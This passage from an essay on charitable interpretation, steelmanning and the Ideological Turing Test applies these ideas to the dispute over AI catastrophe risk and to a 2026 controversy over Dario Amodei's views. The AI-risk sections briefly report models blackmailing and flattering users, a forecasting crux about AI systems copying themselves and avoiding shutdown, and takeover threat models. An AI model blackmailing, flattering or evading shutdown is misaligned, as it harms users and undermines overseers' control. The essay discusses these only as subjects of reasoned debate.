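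A speaker's answer does not always reveal what she originally meant. Lewiński describes someone who makes a vague argument and struggles to clarify it until a bystander suggests a much better version. "Yes, this is what I was trying to say", she replies. That may be true, or she may have just adopted a new argument. Loyola's third step also assumes that the listener knows better. This may suit a spiritual director, but in a debate between equals, each must be able to correct the other.

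### Fairness and truth

Stevens (2021) argues in *Charity for moral reasons?* that people have a moral duty to interpret each other's arguments charitably, though other considerations can outweigh it. How much effort this duty requires depends on the kind of conversation. A lawyer in court presumably owes the other side less than a friend owes someone they are helping think through a decision. Outside institutions such as courts, people partly choose what kind of conversation to have, and Stevens holds them responsible for that choice too.

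Jonathan Adler wanted a justification for charity that did not depend on ethics or on success in debate. Govier's *On Adler On Charity* quotes a passage from his 1982 article saying that charity should first be justified by its importance for "finding out whether the conclusion is correct". Someone who refutes the strong premise about the pool has learned almost nothing about whether the pool should close. The University of Idaho's *Expanded Notes on Charity* also offers students a more selfish reason, which is that critics make their own position look better by attacking an argument in its strongest form.

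Suppose a resident argues about whether to close a pool but does not mention a care home that is relevant to the decision. She deserves a fair hearing for her own argument, but not credit for a point she never made. A councillor deciding whether to close the pool should still consider the care home, whoever thinks of it. People seeking the truth therefore have reason to go beyond reconstructing an argument and improve it, as steelmanning does, but in fairness they must say that the improvement is theirs.

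### Rapoport's rules

Dennett popularised a set of rules for criticising other people's views in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). He named them after Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace researcher. In order, they are:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that she says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree with her, especially any that are not widely accepted.
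3. Mention anything you have learned from her.
4. Only then start to criticise.

Dennett wrote these rules from memory of a lost correspondence, and they differ from what Rapoport had proposed in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). Rapoport wanted to know what would happen if Americans and Soviets debated their ideologies instead of exchanging propaganda. He later explained in *Three Modes of Conflict* (1978) that each side would first have to state the other's case, and keep trying until the other side agreed the statement was fair.

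Each side would then have to state the conditions under which the other's view would be justified. Rapoport thought such conditions always exist, however absurd the view. If someone says white is black, one can answer that this is true of a photographic negative. Often the two sides then only have to check the facts to see whether the conditions hold. The 1960 book also had a chapter on what Rapoport called the assumption of similarity, which meant looking for the opponent's faults in oneself and for one's own virtues in the opponent.

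Dennett's list is weaker for leaving out the rule about stating the conditions under which an opponent is right. The resident is right about the pool if, say, the council cannot afford the losses and swimmers have somewhere else to go. A critic who says so turns a dispute about principle into questions about the council's budget and whether swimmers can get to another pool by bus. Someone following Dennett's list could agree that money is tight and thank the resident for her figures without finding out what they disagree about.

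Rapoport required critics to restate an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts as fair. Dennett sets a higher standard, hoping the opponent will find the restatement better than her own. That encourages critics to improve the argument, and the opponent's approval is a poor safeguard against this, since people are happy to accept improvements.

The evidence that the rules work is mostly anecdotal. Dennett treasured a letter from Robert Kane, a philosopher whose theory of free will he rejected, who called Dennett's account of it "generally fair". Dennett admitted that others he criticized were less cordial, and that fair criticism can be harder to bear. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a critic broadly agreed with Rapoport's principles but complained that Rapoport had not followed them when commenting on the critic's own work. During the Vietnam War, Rapoport concluded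 that his method was mostly irrelevant to opposing a government at war.

Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, defends the rules as a way of showing respect, and says readers may be more likely to trust a critic who follows them. But he accepts that some audiences prefer harsher criticism, and that the rules may make little sense against bad faith or plain mistakes of fact or logic. He favours a presumption that scholars, judges and lawyers writing briefs should follow them. Rapoport did not count courtroom argument as real debate, because lawyers try to persuade the judge and not each other. A fair summary of the other side's case may still win the judge's trust, even if opposing counsel never approves it.

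### Authors who cannot answer

A dead author can't explain what he meant or approve a restatement, so his readers need a presumption to start from. In 1757 the German philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier proposed one that he called hermeneutic equity. It holds that an interpreter should prefer the meaning that best fits the author's perfections, such as intelligence and honesty, until someone proves otherwise. A reader who finds a contradiction in a careful writer's work should therefore first suspect that she has misread it.

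In *Truth and Method* (1960), Hans-Georg Gadamer held that we always begin by assuming that a text is complete and coherent, and that its claims are true. When a friend's letter arrives with news, we believe it. We ask why our friend might have thought so only if something in the letter fails to make sense. Gadamer was describing how understanding works, so his presumption is closer to Davidson's principle than to Scriven's advice.

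The historian Quentin Skinner attacked such expectations in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969). He argued that readers who expect a great author to have a coherent system will build one for him. They call John Locke a liberal, for example, because of views he held in his fifties but would have rejected in his thirties. They also find modern doctrines in old books. The fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua distinguished the ruler's executive role from the people's role as lawmakers. Modern readers took this for the doctrine of the separation of powers, but that doctrine was based on the fear that concentrated power endangers liberty, which entered the debate about two centuries after his death. Skinner's test was that an account of what a writer meant cannot be right if the writer could never have been brought to accept it. This is close to Rapoport's first rule,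 adapted for people who can no longer be asked.

Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, describes how charity can lead us to misread a text. When a great philosopher makes a statement we find unacceptable, we cannot believe he would say anything so foolish, so we attribute a different statement to him, sometimes even the opposite one.

Melamed's neatest example is about Spinoza's modes, the things that depend on the one substance he believed in. In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that modes were tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple, because he thought tropes "are nonsense". By 2001 Bennett had decided that tropes were "just fine" and argued that Spinoza's modes were tropes after all. Melamed asks why Bennett's change of mind should have changed Spinoza's views in a book published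 in 1677.

Melamed finds the same habit in readings of Spinoza's politics. The historian Jonathan Israel credits Spinoza with modern values including toleration, democracy and sexual equality. But Spinoza wanted a national religion with magnificent temples, in which only patricians or senators could perform the main rites, while other faiths would have only small, scattered buildings. He also wrote that women do not by nature have equal rights with men. Melamed argues that readers who make Spinoza a modern liberal lose the main benefit of reading him, which is a well-argued challenge to what they already believe. Melamed would allow charity mainly, and perhaps only, where an author contradicts himself within a single text. Even there, readers should first consider whether the author changed his mind, was undecided, or meant the contradiction.

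The best reply is to be charitable about an author's reasoning without expecting his conclusions to be true. Skinner himself later recommended something like this when he wrote that historians should try to make past beliefs look as rational as possible, whether or not they are true. For example, the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin believed in witches, which was not unreasonable for someone who took the Bible to be an authority on the subject.

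Melamed needs this kind of charity too, because readers must work out the premises Spinoza left unstated before they can tell whether his views are well argued. In the Dutch Republic, Calvinist ministers wanted influence over the government, and a state that controlled public worship could restrain them. Reading Spinoza with this background in mind applies Grandy's principle of humanity to a text, and it makes his national religion look more reasonable but no more liberal.

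Even Bennett's approach has some merit. As long as he thought tropes were nonsense, he could hardly see how Spinoza might have believed in them. Changing his mind let him consider a reading he had ruled out too early, but he still needed evidence from Spinoza's own words to show that it was correct.

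## Steelmanning, its critics and the dispute over AI risk

A historian who improves Spinoza's arguments misreports him, but someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true has more freedom to change the argument for it. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, advised people who wanted to win a dispute to refute their opponent's argument, and people who wanted the truth to repair the argument first and then fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

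Muehlhauser (2011), in *Better Disagreement*, passed this advice on to readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well. The programmer Paul Graham had ranked kinds of disagreement from name-calling up to refuting an opponent's central point, and Muehlhauser added Kaas's advice as a new top level. In a footnote he defined a "steel man" as an improved argument that is harder to defeat than the original. As an example, he cited the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, an atheist who repaired Richard Dawkins's main argument against God and then showed that the repaired version also failed.

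Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, traces the phrase "steel man" to a 2003 joke about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into steel. Chana Messinger's essay "Knocking Down a Steel Man" (2012) described steelmanning as addressing the best form of someone's argument, "even if it's not the one they presented".

Around the same time, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made "charity over absurdity" the motto of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote that if you can't see how anyone could believe something so stupid, it is more likely that you have misunderstood them than that they have reasoned badly. This applies Quine's maxim about bad translation to people who speak the same language. Alexander wanted readers to find out what other people think, whereas Messinger's practice lets readers depart from those views.

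### One claim, treated both ways

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether people understand their opponents. Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain conservative views but that conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. Caplan called this the Ideological Turing Test (ITT), after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

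Suppose Maria says that nobody should eat genetically modified food because it is unnatural. To pass an ITT, a critic would have to explain why this matters to her, and Maria can say whether the explanation is right. Perhaps she thinks people have tested ordinary crops by eating them for thousands of years, and that engineers who rearrange genes are too confident about what they know.

A critic who steelmans Maria might argue instead that patents on modified seeds give a few companies too much power over farmers. That may be a better reason to avoid the food, but she would still refuse to eat it if the patents expired. The patents are therefore not a "crux" for her, which is the term for a claim that would change her conclusion if she changed her mind about it.

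People are often poor at describing what their opponents think. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had 2,212 Americans fill out a questionnaire about moral values, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants knew which side cared more about values such as loyalty or fairness, but they exaggerated the differences and overstated even their own side's views. Liberals were the least accurate about both groups. The task was easier than Caplan's test because nobody had to produce an argument or fool a judge. Even so, many participants would have started from a caricature if they had tried to improve the other side's case.

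### Arguments that nobody holds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that "steel-man" versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) quotes him along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky thought steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison", because the critic's supposed improvement is worse than what the other person had in mind.

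Ozy Brennan's essay *Against Steelmanning* (2016) gives the example of a liberal who rebuilds a Marxist's argument. She will keep the parts that sound strong to a liberal and may throw out the ideas she could have learned from. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) adds that steelmanners assume, before they have tried to refute an argument, that it needs their help.

Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's models of it. If repairing a flawed criticism of his ideas exposes a real weakness, he learns something he would have missed by refuting the original. Programmers do this so often that they have no name for it. When a colleague suggests a change to some code, they accept it with changes of their own. Davis couldn't pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception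 and doesn't think he has to. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass one before they tell him about his mistakes, because he would then hear about fewer of them.

The comparison with code makes steelmanning look a little more reliable than it is. A programmer who drops something essential from a colleague's suggestion will often find out when the program fails, but the liberal will find out only if she asks the Marxist. Davis accepts that some people make arguments worse while believing that they are improving them, and he recommends the ITT to them, but they are unlikely to notice that they need it. Asking "Is this what you mean?" takes so little effort that it makes sense to ask it more often than Davis suggests.

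Yudkowsky described a way to use both practices. A critic can tell someone that she rejects their reason for a claim but will grant the claim because of a different argument, and ask whether they can move on. She must be ready for them to say no because the original reason matters later. One of Davis's readers suggested, more simply, that people steelman positions rather than persons.

Some of Muehlhauser's first readers asked whether a critic should mention the improved argument at all. One wrote that if she can refute it, mentioning it only risks looking smug, since "a dead steel man is as dead as a dead straw man", and that if she can't, she may be wrong and should say so. Another reader thought mentioning it could still be useful, because the opponent might later think of the better version and return to the view she had given up.

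### Being friendly and being accurate

Bensinger criticises charity more than steelmanning, which he calls a useful niche skill. He thinks talk of charity turns the factual question of what someone believes into a game of awarding points fairly to both sides. The word also lets someone whose view has just been made to sound absurd reply "That's uncharitable" without explaining what a better version would be.

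He would keep two of the things people call charity, civility and correcting for the common bias towards thinking badly of opponents, but as separate goals. He suggests learning to tell them apart by practising on cases where they conflict. For instance, passing Maria's ITT might mean attributing to her an argument that she believes but that is *less* plausible than the one about patents.

Davis's case for steelmanning survives this criticism because it doesn't depend on kindness. He imagines a "selfish seeker of truth" who repairs other people's arguments for her own benefit. Govier's moderate charity mostly survives it too, since she uses plausibility only to choose between readings that the words support equally well.

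Bensinger's criticism does apply to a technique that another of Muehlhauser's readers recommended. When people say something indefensible, this reader tells them "Surely you don't mean this", knowing that they do, and offers a sounder claim so that they can retreat without losing face. This may well change more minds than a refutation would, but it misleads anyone listening about what the person thought. Bensinger concedes that the vagueness of "charity" may help people to drop false views in this way, but still concludes that people should stop using the word.

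### Iron men

Some scholars of argument object that even an accurate label does not always justify a repair. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call an unsuitable repair an "iron man". Their main example is a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party reconciled its opposition to all tax rises with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had done so, and his spokesman interrupted to say, wrongly, that Stahl had her facts wrong. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates fell over Reagan's presidency as a whole. Cantor had not made this much better claim, and by attributing it to him the blogger made Stahl look careless.

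Aikin and Casey accept that repairing arguments often helps people find the truth, and that teachers need to do it. A student might say that John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, is impossible because nobody in it could know what they wanted. A professor who restates this as a point about how our relationships make us who we are shows the student how to argue better. But if another student responds to Descartes's demon with a long story about cough syrup, trying to repair the response would waste the class's time.

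They consider a repair fallacious in any of four situations:

1. The argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after the repair.
2. The repair would take time that more important issues need.
3. Responding to this speaker would encourage more bad arguments.
4. The repaired version makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

Davis could accept most of this list. He declines to study extrasensory perception because he lacks the time, so he doesn't think truth-seekers must repair everything. The blogger could have avoided the fourth problem by writing that Cantor was wrong but that a nearby claim was true. The third problem is harder to avoid, because a critic who labels each improvement as her own still rewards careless people with attention. Davis has in mind two people who both want the truth, while Aikin and Casey are thinking of internet trolls and audiences.

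### Who studies the case for AI risk

Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are long, and most people hear only the beginning. In *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019), the economist Philip Trammell explained why this matters. If an argument has five steps, and half the readers who reach each step find it implausible and stop, about 31 of 1,000 people will reach the end, and all of them will accept the argument. Anyone who consults only those who have studied the whole case will find complete agreement, even though every step put off half the people who reached it.

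This selection effect hampers both sides. The people who stopped early could not pass an ITT for people worried about AI, and the people who continued have mostly heard hasty objections. A worried researcher could try to build the objections that a patient sceptic would have made, but she may not be good at it because she found all five steps convincing. Paying sceptics to study the arguments would probably work better.

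Sceptics also have to decide which argument to study. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites it. The three founded Mechanize, and the company's critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they considered it the nearest thing to a canonical case. In their summary, the book's argument is that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

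Critics who want clearly stated premises can find them in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It divides the case into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these, Carlsmith first put the risk by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and he later raised it to more than 10 per cent. The report does not represent the views of everyone who is worried about AI, but a critic can use it to say exactly which premise she disputes and how far her probability differs from his.

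Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite real misbehaviour by AI models, including blackmail, flattery and antisemitism, but Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model's friendliness proves little, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a colleague's home-made cookies could similarly be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

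When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wished that Barnett and colleagues had strengthened the argument before refuting it. This reader argued that AI would not have to be alien to be dangerous, because human preferences differ too, and a single person who became superintelligent could cause a disaster merely by being selfish. Another reader replied that many people believe the argument as Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it, so somebody has to address that version.

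Refuting the published argument can show that the book fails to prove its conclusion, but not that AI is safe, because the version without alien preferences might still be sound. Barnett and colleagues touch on that version when they suggest that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AI that was morally similar to them. The reader denies that superintelligent humans would be safe, and this looks like a crux.

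Other readers defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. If a theory predicts dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, not finding it in weaker ones is poor evidence against the theory. Barnett and colleagues had already replied that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The attack on a real software project in July 2026, after their essay was published, does not settle the dispute. It was more serious than the flattery and cheating they expected to be the main risks, but it was not a plot against humanity.

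### Understanding without agreement

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. The participants were 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

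The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would report that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

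The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly such harm would come.

The project had 22 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show what steelmanning or ITTs do in general, and its estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI. Its results are still evidence that understanding each other does not always lead people to agree. Participants could at least stop arguing about what the other side thought and work on their actual disagreements.

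### What Dario Amodei thinks

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She linked this view to Amodei's past remarks, and the article's headline included the phrase "surrendering human free will". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted that. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026) in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

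Several of the remarks are on record. In a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said of decisions on which lives depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In the same interview, as transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), he said that AI should not replace judges or the Supreme Court. A 2024 essay of his describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

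The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around, but omits context that changes its meaning considerably. Mills explains that Amodei was talking about research, with AI systems acting as professors and humans as their graduate students.

In his reply, Amodei distinguished governing from completing tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish.

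Each side can be read in three ways.

| Reading | Amodei | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | He has favoured giving AI some life-critical decisions, has described an economy in which it would distribute resources, and opposes letting it govern. | It attributes a broad view about handing over authority to some Anthropic staff, and support for handing over particular kinds of decision to Amodei. |
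| Charitable | By "turn it over" he meant tasks within limits that people set. The passage about the economy was speculation. | By "free will" it meant people's control over important decisions, which his remarks do concern. |
| Steelmanned | People still govern themselves when they delegate a decision that they can inspect and take back, as parliaments do with central banks. | The power to take decisions back is worth little once people no longer understand them, and many harmless delegations could lead to that. |

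The charitable readings are less certain than the accurate ones, which anyone can check against the published words. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks supports the charitable reading of him, but he drew it in this form after the report appeared, so it could be a clarification or a change of emphasis.

Neither side made the steelmanned arguments in this exchange, although Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that humans will no longer understand the systems that control the world. Presenting the argument about central banks as Amodei's would make Axios seem to have attacked a straw man, and presenting the argument about delegation as what Axios reported would make Amodei seem to have dodged it.

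The passage about the economy is the hardest to classify, because distributing a society's resources could count as a task or as a form of government. Loyola would advise asking what each side meant. The Straits Times reported that Amodei's reply did not address the remarks Axios had quoted. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the report "speaks for itself".
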